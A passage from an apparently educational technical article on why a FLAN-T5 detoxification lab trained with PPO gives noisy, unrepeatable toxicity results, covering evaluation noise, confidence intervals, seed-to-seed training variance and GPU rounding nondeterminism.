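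The agreement did not hold for the highest-scoring texts. Welbl and colleagues examined texts that Perspective API scored above 0.75. As they applied stronger detoxification, the average classifier score for this group stayed around 0.85, while the average human rating dropped almost to zero. Most of the high-scoring texts that remained were false alarms. For one detoxified model, 30.2% of them contained the word "gay", which reflects a known tendency of toxicity classifiers to react to words for identity groups. The human raters were also often unsure how to judge sarcasm, news-style descriptions of violence, and text that quotes something toxic.

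Those experiments used another classifier and much stronger interventions than ten steps of PPO, so their numbers don't apply to the lab. The lab's texts also score far below 0.75. But the lab's mean depends heavily on the one or two highest-scoring texts, and a false alarm in one of them can change the result. In an example slopez gives from the lab, the pair of summaries with the largest difference in reward, about 0.6, concerned Alice's ill mother, and neither summary contained anything offensive.

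With only eleven texts, a learner can print each text's score and read the two or three highest-scoring texts from each evaluation. If a high score comes from a harmless word or from something rude in the dialogue, a lower score wouldn't mean a better model.

### Standard deviation and standard error

In Fernando's "before" scoring of "0.0297, 0.0336", the second number is the standard deviation of the individual scores, though it is easy to misread as a margin of error larger than the score itself. It doesn't get systematically smaller with a larger test, because scoring more texts doesn't make them more alike.

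The uncertainty of a mean is its standard error, which shrinks as the number of prompts grows. In this notebook, it equals the printed standard deviation divided by √10. The divisor is √10 rather than √11, despite there being eleven scores, because the function computes the standard deviation by dividing by 11 instead of 10. Fernando's "before" score has a standard error of 0.0106, the same as in the first row of the table of dialogues and summaries.

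The standard error estimates how much the mean would vary if each test used a new random set of eleven dialogues. A rerun uses the same eleven, and on those the mean varies by about 0.0065. The printed standard deviation is about five times that and the standard error about 1.6 times, so both overstate how much the score would change in a rerun.

Research papers can cause the same confusion when they print a ± sign without explaining it. The checklist attached to *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) includes an instruction to state whether an error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error, and which factors of variation it covers. Another mistake in the notebook is calculating a percentage "improvement" for the standard deviation as well, which for Fernando was −95.62%. That figure mostly reflects whether a scoring happened to include a high value.

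### Percentages of a very small number

The notebook divides the change in toxicity by the starting mean of about 0.03, so small absolute changes become large percentages. In Fernando's run, the average probability of "hate" rose by 0.0137, or 1.4 percentage points, which the notebook reported as 46% worse. If the starting mean had been 0.30, the same change would have been less than 5%.

The best and worst results on record, about +57% and −74%, come from changes of the same absolute size. The mean toxicity score fell by 0.0241 in *Week3-Lab3-Detoxification* and rose by 0.0241 in the second published notebook.

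The percentage change also depends on the starting mean, which is noisy. A rise of 0.01 would be a 55% increase for a learner whose "before" score was 0.0183, the lowest reported, but a 24% increase for one who started from 0.0420, the highest in the table of learners' results. The two learners could have the same model, changed by the same amount.

A fall in the average toxicity score from 0.03 to 0.015 is a 50% reduction, and that percentage is useful when the starting score is precise. For a test this small, the two means, their difference, and an estimate of the noise in that difference are more informative.

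### Why the usual intervals fail

Researchers often express uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, which is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which the mean of many independent scores is approximately normally distributed even if the individual scores aren't. Miller recommends the interval for tests with many questions.

For Fernando's trained model, the formula gives an interval from 0.003 to 0.084. The standard adjustment for a sample of eleven replaces 1.96 with 2.23, which lowers the start of the interval to −0.003. A probability can't be negative, so the method is a poor fit.

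The more serious fault is that such intervals are often too narrow. For example, if 95% of the texts in a pool score 0.02 and the other 5% score 0.25, the true mean is 0.0315. A random sample of eleven has a 57% chance of including no high-scoring text. All eleven scores are then 0.02, their standard deviation is zero, and the 95% interval shrinks to the single value 0.02, which misses the true mean. Nothing in the sample reveals the error. In this simplified example, the "95%" interval contains the true mean only about 43% of the time.

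*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested these intervals on 80,000 simulated sets of results with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, each marked right or wrong. The 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. The bootstrap, which redraws scores at random from the existing results to see how the mean varies, was also unreliable on small tests. Its obvious weakness in the lab is that it can't draw a high score that isn't among the eleven.

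For right-or-wrong results, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions, or a simple Bayesian calculation. Neither applies directly to a toxicity score that can take any value between 0 and 1, but both work for a count of texts that score above 0.5. In Fernando's run, that count was zero out of eleven both before and after training. The usual formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 26%, which fairly reflects how little eleven texts can show about the rest of the pool.

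With a continuous score, a better remedy is to estimate the variation from more dialogues. Qiu tested a similar approach on GSM-Symbolic with ten templates. Intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time, and a bootstrap that redrew whole templates raised this to 85%. Widening the intervals with an estimate of the variation from separate pilot questions raised it to at least 93%. In the lab, the unused part of the test set could serve as the pilot. Scoring the starting model once on a few hundred of those dialogues would show how often high scores occur.

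### How often a real improvement looks like a worsening

Suppose the training works, and truly lowers the mean toxicity on the eleven dialogues by 10%. With a starting mean of 0.0304, the average of the learners' "before" scores, that is a fall of 0.0030. The scoring noise in the difference between "before" and "after" has a standard deviation of 0.0092, three times as large. If the noise is normally distributed, the chance that it outweighs the improvement and the notebook prints a negative number is:

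Φ(−0.0030 ÷ 0.0092) = Φ(−0.33) ≈ 0.37

Here Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. More than a third of learners with a truly better model would get a result showing that it had become worse. The noise estimate is uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval puts the probability of this error between 32% and 43%. Using ten summaries per dialogue would reduce it to about 15%.

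*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) develops two measures for studies in which noise is large compared with the true effect. Both apply only to statistically significant estimates, usually those more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The sign error rate (Type S) is the probability that such an estimate has the wrong sign. The exaggeration ratio (Type M, for magnitude) is the average size of such an estimate divided by the size of the true effect.

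The following figures come from their formulas, applied to the lab's scoring noise of 0.0092.

| True improvement | Chance that the notebook prints a worsening | Chance of a significant result | Sign error rate | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37% | 6% | 18% | 7.2 |
| 20% | 25% | 10% | 4% | 3.7 |
| 30% | 16% | 17% | 1% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 5% | 38% | under 0.1% | 1.6 |

In the first row, a result must differ from zero by at least 0.018, or 59% of the starting mean, to count as significant. A true improvement of 10% can pass that test only when chance makes it look about six times larger or reverses it, which is why the significant results exaggerate the effect so much. A learner who gets a striking improvement and concludes that the training works very well is probably seeing a small effect greatly enlarged by chance.

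Researchers often design studies to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect they expect, which requires a true effect of 2.8 standard errors. In the lab, that would be an 85% reduction in toxicity. Ten small training steps are very unlikely to reduce toxicity that much, particularly if the dialogues account for part of the score.

Gelman and Carlin insist that the assumed effect must come from outside the result being examined. In one of their examples, a study reported that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a girl as their first child. Earlier research on sex ratios suggested that any real difference was well under 1 point. If the true difference were 0.3 points, a significant result from a study of that size would have the wrong sign about 40% of the time and exaggerate the difference 25-fold on average. Taking the 57% improvement in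 *Week3-Lab3-Detoxification* as the lab's true effect would make the same mistake, because a result that large is likely to owe much of its size to luck. There is no good outside estimate for ten steps of PPO on this model, so the table covers several possible effect sizes.

Lakens (2025) argues in *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”* that Type S errors are conceptually incoherent because their calculation excludes the possibility that the true effect is exactly zero. He also argues that other statistical tools explain exaggerated effects better. Gelman replied that he and Carlin still recommend using Type S and M errors regularly, and that he now finds them useful for estimates in general, not only statistically significant ones.

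The disagreement has little bearing on the 37%, because the notebook doesn't run a significance test. It prints the percentage whatever its size, and learners read a minus sign as a failure. If the true effect is exactly zero, half of all runs will still show a minus sign.

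## Randomness in training: seeds, prompt order and ten small updates

The error rates above assume that training has the same true effect in every run. But each run ends with a different checkpoint, and some of these checkpoints may be more toxic than others. Training variance is the spread of true toxicity among checkpoints trained with the same data, settings and number of steps. Scoring one checkpoint more times reduces evaluation noise but not training variance.

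### The random draws in a training step

The value head gets its starting weights once, before training begins. The other draws below recur in all ten steps.

| Random draw | What it decides | In an unchanged rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Value head's starting weights | The reward that PPO expects for each token | Different |
| Choice of 16 dialogues | What the model has to summarise | Same |
| Maximum length, 100 to 400 tokens | Where an overlong summary stops | Same |
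| Tokens of the summaries | The text that PPO learns from | Same in the first step, then probably different |
| Dropout | Which signals the network ignores | Same at first, then probably different |
| Order of the mini-batches | Which summaries PPO uses together | Same at first, then possibly different |

The trainer's default seed fixes the choice of dialogues and the maximum lengths, so both repeat across runs. The maximum length rarely matters, since most summaries in Fernando's table end after a few dozen tokens. Mini-batches matter more. The notebook sets their size to 4, so PPO splits each batch of 16 summaries into four groups and updates the weights after each group, which makes 40 updates in ten steps.

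Before the updates, the trainer combines the classifier's rating of each summary with the KL penalty:

total reward = "not hate" output − β × Σ [log p(token) − log p_ref(token)]

The sum is over the tokens of the summary, where p is the probability that the model being trained gives to a token, p_ref is the reference model's probability for the same token, and β is 0.2 by default in TRL. Each token receives its own part of the penalty, and the last token also receives the classifier's output.

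PPO then calculates an advantage A for each token, which measures how much better the result was than the value head predicted. It adjusts the weights to raise the average of this quantity over all tokens:

min(r × A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

The ratio r is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the summary, and the clip function holds r between 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.30. Raising it above 0.36 doesn't improve the PPO objective any further if the token's advantage is positive, and neither does lowering it below 0.24 if the advantage is negative. Clipping limits how far one step can move the model, but it doesn't make the direction of the step more accurate.

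### Why sixteen summaries give a noisy update

The direction comes from the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would alter the quantity above. The ideal gradient would average over every summary the model might write of every training dialogue. PPO estimates it from 16 summaries, or from four within a mini-batch. An estimate from 16 summaries has a quarter of the noise of an estimate from one.

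That is not enough, because a single summary is a poor guide when most of the differences in reward come from the dialogues. Given the correlation of 0.82 between the rewards in Fernando's table, the wording of the summaries accounts for less than a fifth of the variation. The conversation about a contract, for example, gets a high reward almost whatever the model writes, so PPO should not give the model credit for it.

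The value head is meant to remove the dialogue's share of the reward. A well-trained value head would predict a high reward for the contract and a low one for an argument, and only the difference between the actual and predicted reward would count as an advantage. The lab's value head starts from random weights and trains for only ten steps. Its errors matter most for the early tokens of a summary, because TRL's default settings reduce a reward's influence by 5% for each token of distance. In a 40-token summary, the classifier's rating reaches the first token at 0.95³⁹, or 14%, of its full strength. The rest of the signal comes from the value head's predictions, which are arbitrary at the start of training.

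The trainer also rescales the advantages so that they average zero. In Fernando's log, the average advantage is within 0.00000002 of zero in all ten steps, although the notebook's instructions are to look for it to rise. This rescaling means that whether a summary counts as good or bad depends partly on the other summaries in its group. A mediocre summary can become more likely if it is grouped with three bad ones, but less likely if the other three are good.

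The KL penalty adds more noise than the classifier does. Fernando's KL values average 28, which at a β of 0.2 takes 5.7 points off the reward of a typical summary, while the classifier's output is usually about 2. The average penalty per step ranges from 4.4 to 7.5 points. The logged mean return, which is the reward still to come at each token, averaged over the batch, ranges from −1.02 to −0.25 and has a correlation of −0.95 with the KL. So most of the change in reward between batches in that run had little to do with toxicity.

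More steps average out some of this noise, but 160 summaries are few. Consider one weight in the adapter. The trainer's default optimizer, Adam, divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so the weight moves by roughly the learning rate η at each update, whether or not the gradient is informative. If s is the true gradient divided by the standard deviation of its noise, the movement after N updates is roughly:

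η × (N × s ± √N)

Suppose s is 0.05. After 40 updates, the useful part of the movement is 2η and the random part is typically 6.3η, about three times as much. The weight would need 1,600 updates for the useful part to be twice the random part, which is 400 steps, or most of one pass through the training dialogues. The model's behaviour may be less noisy than this, because random movements in millions of weights partly cancel.

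Larger batches also help. Hugging Face found that training converged more smoothly with larger mini-batches in its detoxification example. Another remedy is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which keeps PPO's clipping but has no value head. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for that prompt, which removes the prompt's own contribution to the reward. In *SD-Search*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train models that answer questions using a search tool. They trained for 200 steps with a batch size of 256, so their models learned from at least 51,200 scored answers.

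### How small differences grow over ten steps

In supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers, every run uses the same texts and the seed mostly changes their order. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from texts it writes itself, so a change in the model also changes its later training data.

Two unchanged reruns of the lab start to diverge after the first step because of their value heads, and even a very small difference is enough to separate them further. If the two models are so similar that the same random number picks a different token only once in a thousand draws, a batch of 16 summaries with 40 tokens each, or 640 draws, still has a 1 − 0.999⁶⁴⁰, or 47%, chance of containing at least one different token. After a different token, the rest of that summary usually changes. If its length changes too, every later summary in the batch gets different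 random numbers, because the program takes them all from one sequence. Within a few steps, the two reruns are probably learning from different summaries of the same dialogues.

Over a long training run, such differences can grow. If a phrase happens to earn a high reward early on, the model writes it more often, which gives PPO more chances to reward it. Ten small steps leave little time for this, and the lab's checkpoints probably differ mainly because each learned from a different small sample.

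### Estimating training variance from the learners' scores

The learners' scores allow a rough estimate of how much the checkpoints differ. The "before" scores all come from one downloaded checkpoint, so their spread is evaluation noise. Each "after" score comes from a different trained checkpoint, so the "after" scores contain evaluation noise and training variance together. If the two are independent, their variances add, and subtraction gives an estimate:

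training variance = variance of "after" scores − variance of "before" scores

In the eleven runs for which both scores are known, the standard deviation is 0.0107 for the "after" scores and 0.0065 for the "before" scores, which leaves 0.0084 for training. Taken at face value, that is 28% of the average "before" score and larger than the evaluation noise, but the figure depends heavily on which reports are included.

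| Scores included | "Before" standard deviation | "After" standard deviation | Left for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven runs | 0.0065 | 0.0107 | 0.0084 |
| All eleven, plus Pablo's "before" score | 0.0078 | 0.0107 | 0.0072 |
| Without the best result | 0.0056 | 0.0092 | 0.0073 |
| Without the worst result | 0.0068 | 0.0087 | 0.0054 |
| Without the best and the worst | 0.0058 | 0.0070 | 0.0039 |

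*Week3-Lab3-Detoxification* has the best result, and the second published notebook, *fine tune flan T5 gen ai rlhf ppo* (2023), has the worst. One summary may account for much of the worst run's "after" score of 0.0565. The printed mean and standard deviation imply that the highest of the eleven texts scored between 0.15 and 0.28, or 24% to 46% of the eleven scores' total.

Even with all eleven runs, the difference in spread could be chance. The "after" variance is 2.7 times the "before" variance. If training added no variance and the scores were normally distributed, a ratio that large would turn up about 7% of the time. Skewed scores like the lab's make large ratios more common, so the true probability is probably higher. The 95% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from 0.7 to 9.9, which includes 1, the ratio we would expect if training added no variance.

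A clearly non-significant result would not have proved much either. If the true ratio is 2.7, eleven runs have only about a 30% chance of producing a significant difference at the usual 5% level. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 34 runs.

Differences between checkpoints may not explain all of the extra spread. The average "after" score is higher, at 0.0363 against 0.0304, and scores close to zero tend to vary more as their average rises. If evaluation noise grows in proportion to the mean, the estimated contribution of training falls from 0.0084 to 0.0073. The trained models may also be noisier to score, as the fine-tuned models in Fraser and colleagues' repeated evaluations generally were. Selective posting of striking results also widens the spread of "after" scores more than that of "before" scores, since a surprising "after" score prompts most of the complaints.

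Differences between the learners' computers seem a less likely cause. If one machine consistently produced higher scores than another, learners with a high "before" score would tend to have a high "after" score too. The correlation in the eleven pairs is −0.12, but with so few pairs the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.67 to 0.51, so a moderate effect is still possible.

Fernando's comparison of twenty dialogues provides a separate check on one checkpoint. The reward rose by 0.03 on average, with a standard error of 0.08. Judging by the classifier's outputs for the two sentences about the movie, a 46% rise in every text's toxicity score would have lowered the average reward by about 0.2. That drop is well outside the margin of error, so the checkpoint was probably not 46% more toxic across all texts, although the notebook's headline figure suggests it was. The comparison can't exclude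 a rise confined to one or two dialogues. Pablo found more toxicity in over half the rows of that table, but with only twenty rows, this is hard to distinguish from chance.

Training variance in the lab could therefore be close to zero or somewhat larger than the evaluation noise. To narrow this down, someone would have to train the model several times and score every checkpoint repeatedly on the same machine.

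### What repeated training shows in other models

To test how the training seed affects safety, Fraser and colleagues trained each of their two models five times on each of two instruction datasets, changing only the seed. After each of five passes through the data, they scored the checkpoint on the same 440 unsafe requests. They also scored single checkpoints repeatedly. The training was supervised fine-tuning, so the models learned from fixed texts.

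The five models still differed in how often they complied at a temperature of zero, where tokens are not chosen at random. At 0.7, sampling noise added to these differences. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes through the Dolly dataset, the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. Sampling noise alone would have a standard deviation of at most 2 points on 440 requests, and five scores with that much noise typically span less than 5 points. The nine-point range therefore probably includes real differences between the models, but it is also the widest among twenty combinations of model, dataset and number of passes, so its size is partly due to luck.

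The study's main result held despite these differences. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, and this effect was much larger than the variation between seeds. The effect of temperature on the Llama models was smaller and less certain. The ranges at temperatures of 0.7 and zero overlapped so much that a researcher with only one trained model might have concluded that the higher temperature made Llama less harmful. Any effect of ten PPO steps on toxicity is likely to be similarly small.

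In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) found that changing the seed affected accuracy more than any change to data or recipe they had measured. They were fine-tuning models to reason in Greek, using LoRA adapters of the same rank as the lab's, and had spent several weeks building new training datasets because accuracy wouldn't improve. They then retrained one configuration with three different seeds, and it scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on a 1,000-question test, a range of 7.7 points. They used greedy decoding, so the differences didn't come from random sampling of the models' answers.

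The pair give ±3.4 points as the usual error bar for a test of that size and describe training variance as roughly twice as large. If ±3.4 is a 95% margin, its standard error is about 1.7 points, and the standard deviation of 4.4 points between seeds is two and a half times that. But three runs give only a rough estimate of that standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 28 points.

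The scores also don't look like ordinary scatter, because two runs agree closely and one fell far behind. The failed run's model left out the requested answer line in 41% of its responses, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, and its score on logic questions dropped by about 20 points. If this kind of failure occurs in one run out of three, an average over a few runs describes neither the good models nor the bad one. Although the seed had a large effect on accuracy, it had almost none on the behaviour that the training was meant to teach. All three models reasoned in Greek almost all the time, which the original model never did.

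Some of this randomness is absent from the lab. The Greek models' adapters started from random weights that depended on the seed, while everyone who takes the lab downloads the same trained adapter. The Greek training was also much longer, with a learning rate fourteen times as high, so the models could diverge more from one another.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos later trained one of the models further with reinforcement learning, alongside a control that received random rewards. The share of answers without the requested final line fell from 24% to 2.5% with real rewards but stayed flat with random ones, so the improvement came from the rewards rather than the additional training. A learner could use the same control in the lab by training the model several times on random rewards and comparing the checkpoints, which would measure how far toxicity moves when the rewards contain nothing to learn.

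Behavioural scores may be somewhat less stable than knowledge scores. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B (a larger relative of the lab's model) with three seeds each. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" over one with a "10% mortality rate". The bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than factual knowledge did. This may be partly because each bias score is the difference between answers to two versions of a question, so it contains the noise of both. The variation was still small compared with the differences between the two original models, which shaped most of the biases.

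Ma and colleagues' method is closer to the lab's because it repeats reinforcement learning. They retrained two models with GRPO and one with supervised fine-tuning, using five seeds each, and tested them on seven sets of questions. The two GRPO models averaged 42.8% and 40.4% correct, each with a standard deviation of 0.8 points across seeds. The better one came out ahead with every seed, as one would expect when the gap between their averages is three times the standard deviation of either.

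The spread was much larger on the smaller test. For the two GRPO models, it was 2.6 and 2.8 points on Bamboogle, which has 125 questions, and 0.9 and 0.8 points on PopQA, which has 14,267. Randomness in the answers can account for at most 0.4 points on PopQA, so most of the variation there must come from differences between the trained models. The two sources of variation are hard to separate on Bamboogle, as they are with the lab's eleven dialogues.

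Ma and colleagues remark that supervised fine-tuning generally varies less between seeds than reinforcement learning. Their data barely support this. The standard deviation of the model's average was 0.7 points with supervised fine-tuning and 0.8 with reinforcement learning, and five seeds are too few to establish such a small difference. The idea is plausible because in reinforcement learning the model generates its own training data, which gives runs another way to diverge. But a fair test would have to train the same model on the same task with both methods.

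Compared with these results, the lab's estimate of 28% looks very high. The standard deviation in Ma and colleagues' study is about 2% of the average score, and in the Greek study about 6%, despite far longer training. But these percentages depend on which outcome is counted. In Fraser and colleagues' extreme case, nine points is about 12% of the rate at which the models complied with unsafe requests but about 40% of the rate at which they didn't. The lab measures something rarer still, so a small change in the model could change its average toxicity by a large percentage. Training the lab's model ten times to find out would take a little over two and a half hours at the speed of Fernando's run.

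## Why a fixed seed may not repeat the result

Fixing the seed may not stop results from varying between runs. The seed determines a sequence of random numbers, which the program uses in order, so one extra draw early on changes what every later draw returns. A fixed seed therefore repeats a result only if the code makes the same draws in the same order and every other calculation also comes out the same.

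### When the notebook sets its seed

The relevant seed is the trainer's default of 0, not the unused 42 in the data split. Hugging Face's *Trainer* documentation lists this default under PPOConfig, the trainer's settings.

In Hugging Face's source code for the old trainer, that seed takes effect when the notebook creates a trainer. The code calls set_seed(config.seed), which seeds the generators of Python, NumPy and PyTorch, and then prepares the shuffled training data. That copy of the code may be newer than the snapshot the lab installs. The seed doesn't affect the value head or the "before" summaries because the notebook produces them before it creates the trainer. The "after" summaries continue the seeded sequence from where training left it, and that point varies because longer summaries use more random numbers.

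Calling set_seed(0) at the top of the notebook would control the random numbers used for the value head and the "before" score. A second call just before the "after" scoring would stop that score from depending on how many random numbers training had used. To try a different seed, a learner also has to pass it to PPOConfig, because the trainer overwrites any seed set earlier. A learner who changes only the seed at the top will get a new value head and new "before" summaries, but the model will still train on the same 160 dialogues.

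Running cells out of order causes a different problem:

- Rerunning the "after" scoring cell scores the same checkpoint with new random draws, which is harmless.
- Rerunning the training loop gives the already trained model ten more steps on a fresh selection of dialogues.
- Recreating the trainer and then rerunning the loop resets the seed to 0, so the already trained model goes through the same 160 dialogues again.

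In the last two cases, the notebook compares a model trained for twenty steps with the original "before" score, and the printed result doesn't show this. Ryan restarted the notebook before the second run and ran it in one go, so this can't have affected the worse of the two results.

### How rounding changes a summary

Even with the same random numbers, two runs can differ because computers round. A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Bfloat16, a 16-bit number format widely used for language models, is especially coarse. Between 1 and 2 it can hold only multiples of 1/128, or 0.0078125. An example from Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two different orders:

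- **Small numbers first:** 0.0016 + 0.0027 = 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078125.
- **Large number first:** 1 + 0.0016 = 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

In FP32, the ordinary 32-bit format, both orders give the same answer here, although other sums still differ in their last digits.

A language model adds up hundreds or thousands of products for each number it computes. On a graphics processor (GPU), a small program called a kernel can divide such a sum among the cores and then combine the partial totals. Software libraries choose a kernel according to the type of GPU and the size of the job, including the number of texts processed together (the batch size). A different kernel may group the additions differently, which slightly changes the token probabilities.

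Such changes matter most when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one hardware setup, but 46.64% and 46.65% on another. Greedy decoding therefore picks a different word on each setup, and the rest of the text depends on that word.

The lab samples its tokens, so a change in probability can change which token is picked even without a tie. In the "know" and "have" example, about 3 percentage points of probability moved from one token to others, so the same random number would pick a different token at that position at least 3% of the time. Most positions shift far less, but a summary has dozens of positions where the token could change.

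### Does one machine repeat itself?

Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of addition to the scheduling of parallel threads, which would make even a single GPU unpredictable. Thinking Machines Lab quoted and disputed this explanation in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). The lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and every result was identical to the last bit. The kernels that a language model normally uses to generate text don't depend on which core finishes first. On a shared server, the variation comes from the batch size, which depends on how many other people are sending requests.

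To see the effect on text, Thinking Machines Lab asked a large model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. This is good evidence that variation in batch size caused the differences.

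The notebook generates its summaries one at a time, with no other requests in the batch. With a fixed seed, the same machine and the same software, the "before" score should therefore repeat exactly. Training is less certain to repeat because it also computes gradients. Thinking Machines Lab mentions a few operations in that calculation whose fastest versions give results that depend on which core finishes first. Setting `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)` lets PyTorch avoid many such operations, but Yuan and colleagues warn that results may vary even then.

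A learner can check whether training repeats by setting the seed at the top of the notebook and again before the "after" scoring, then running the whole notebook twice from a fresh start. If the "before" scores match and the "after" scores don't, the runs diverged during training.

### Moving to a different machine

Exact repetition is much less likely on another type of GPU. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran three models on four tests with greedy decoding and compared the texts from three types of NVIDIA GPU. In bfloat16, 31% to 100% of the problems, depending on the model and test, gave different text on at least two of the GPUs. Even on one GPU, the text differed in up to 25% of comparisons between seeds, because the problems were batched in different combinations.

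They also measured the gap between the top two tokens at 2.6 million positions. The gap is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a gap of 0.1 means the top token is about 10% more likely than the second. About 1% of positions had a gap below 0.1. In bfloat16, moving to another GPU typically shifted the gap by 0.063, enough to swap the order of the two tokens at some of these positions.

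Their formula gives a rough estimate for the lab. In it, the chance that a greedy token changes is half the share of positions where the gap is smaller than the shift. For their models, that chance is about 0.2% to 0.5% per token. Eleven summaries of 40 tokens contain 440 tokens. If FLAN-T5 ran in bfloat16 and had near-ties as often as those models, moving to another type of GPU would have about a 55% to 90% chance of changing at least one greedy summary.

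More precise arithmetic makes these changes rarer. Yuan and colleagues compared twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On MATH500, over 90% of one reasoning model's answers diverged in bfloat16, but only 2.2% did in FP32. Cooper and colleagues found that the number of changed tokens falls in proportion to the rounding error, with no level of precision at which the changes stop altogether.

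Yuan and colleagues also argue that rounding adds variance to sampled scores. They averaged 16 sampled runs on the 30 questions of AIME'24 under each of six hardware setups, and the averages had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points in bfloat16. Ordinary sampling would produce about as much variation. Hochlehnert and colleagues found a standard deviation of 4.8 points between single runs on this test, and averaging 16 runs would reduce that to 1.2. Once rounding has made two texts diverge, the second is in effect another random sample from almost the same probabilities. In the lab, rounding therefore prevents exact repetition but probably adds very little to the evaluation noise.

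### Deterministic inference

Engineers have built text-generation software that gives the same output whatever else is in the batch, but it is slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with an improved batch-invariant version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models.

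Much of the work in 2026 tries to reduce the slowdown from deterministic inference. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the server load altered SGLang's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. The deterministic modes of SGLang and another program, vLLM, took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. Those modes restrict each operation to one conservative kernel. Detent keeps the fast kernels and fixes only the values through which the batch affects the choice between them, taking 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as the standard settings.

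*CoRun* (2026) instead pads each batch to control its shape, and reports 15–324% more throughput than batch-invariant software. Cooper and colleagues address differences between GPU types. Their kernels gave bit-identical results on all three GPUs tested for the layers that do most of the computation, but other parts of the model could still differ.

Few services routinely use deterministic generation. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that adding a single request for deterministic output forced the whole batch onto slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%. It suggests this may be why people mostly use deterministic generation for debugging and verification. Learners who run the lab on their own machine don't need these systems, but someone who scores a fine-tuned model through a shared service might need one, because a seed can't control the other requests the service is handling.

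### When one program writes and another trains

In large reinforcement-learning systems, one program usually writes the texts quickly and a second computes the gradients. Both load the same weights, but their kernels and precision differ, so they give the same token different probabilities. The model therefore learns from texts sampled with different probabilities from those used to compute its gradients. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that the average difference was small but reached 1.0, the largest possible, for a few tokens.

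This mismatch can ruin a long training run. In one Thinking Machines Lab experiment, the reward collapsed partway through, and the mismatch spiked around step 318. Training went smoothly when the two programs matched exactly, and also when the researchers reweighted to correct for the mismatch. Xin and colleagues also saw a standard GRPO run collapse while a run with exact matching remained stable.

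Rounding is only one source of mismatch. The program that writes may also be using old weights, because large systems don't always update it after every step. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two effects by training a small model for 40 steps on number puzzles:

| Program that writes the answers | Accuracy without correction | Best accuracy with correction |
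|---|---|---|
| Current weights, 16-bit | 46.5% | not needed |
| Current weights, 8-bit | 26.4% | 46.5% |
| Initial weights throughout, 16-bit | 0.2% | 32.0% |

Rounding to 8 bits did serious damage, but a correction removed it completely. Old weights did more damage, and the corrections only partly repaired it. Li and colleagues judged how much deviation mattered by measuring it in units of the KL divergence between two models trained independently with no mismatch. This unit is sensible because even two such runs end with different models.

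The lab largely avoids the problem because one program both generates the summaries and computes the gradients, using the same weights. Some rounding differences remain because the model generates a summary token by token but processes the whole summary at once during training. These differences are unlikely to matter much over ten small steps.

### Changed library versions

A fixed seed may not reproduce a result after the software changes. PyTorch doesn't guarantee the same results from the same seed across versions, or between a GPU and a CPU. TRL's developers have also replaced the PPO interface that the lab uses. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation now places PPO in the library's experimental section, with different arguments and defaults.

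| Setting | Old interface | Current interface |
|---|---|---|
| Default seed | 0 | 42 |
| Default weight of the KL penalty (β) | 0.2, adjusted during training | 0.05 |
| Source of the reward | The notebook calculates it and passes it in | The trainer calls a reward model |
| Value head | Attached to the model | Separate value model |
| Sampling temperature in training | Set by the notebook | 0.7 by default |

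The lab's code won't run on TRL's current interface without changes. In a forum thread that shares its title with Fernando's notebook, *Fine-Tune FLAN-T5 with Reinforcement Learning (PPO) and PEFT to Generate Less-Toxic Summaries*, a learner reported an error about a missing attribute. Someone replied that the lab's trainer has no value_model argument. The current trainer requires one, so the learner had probably installed a newer version of TRL and tried to adapt the code.

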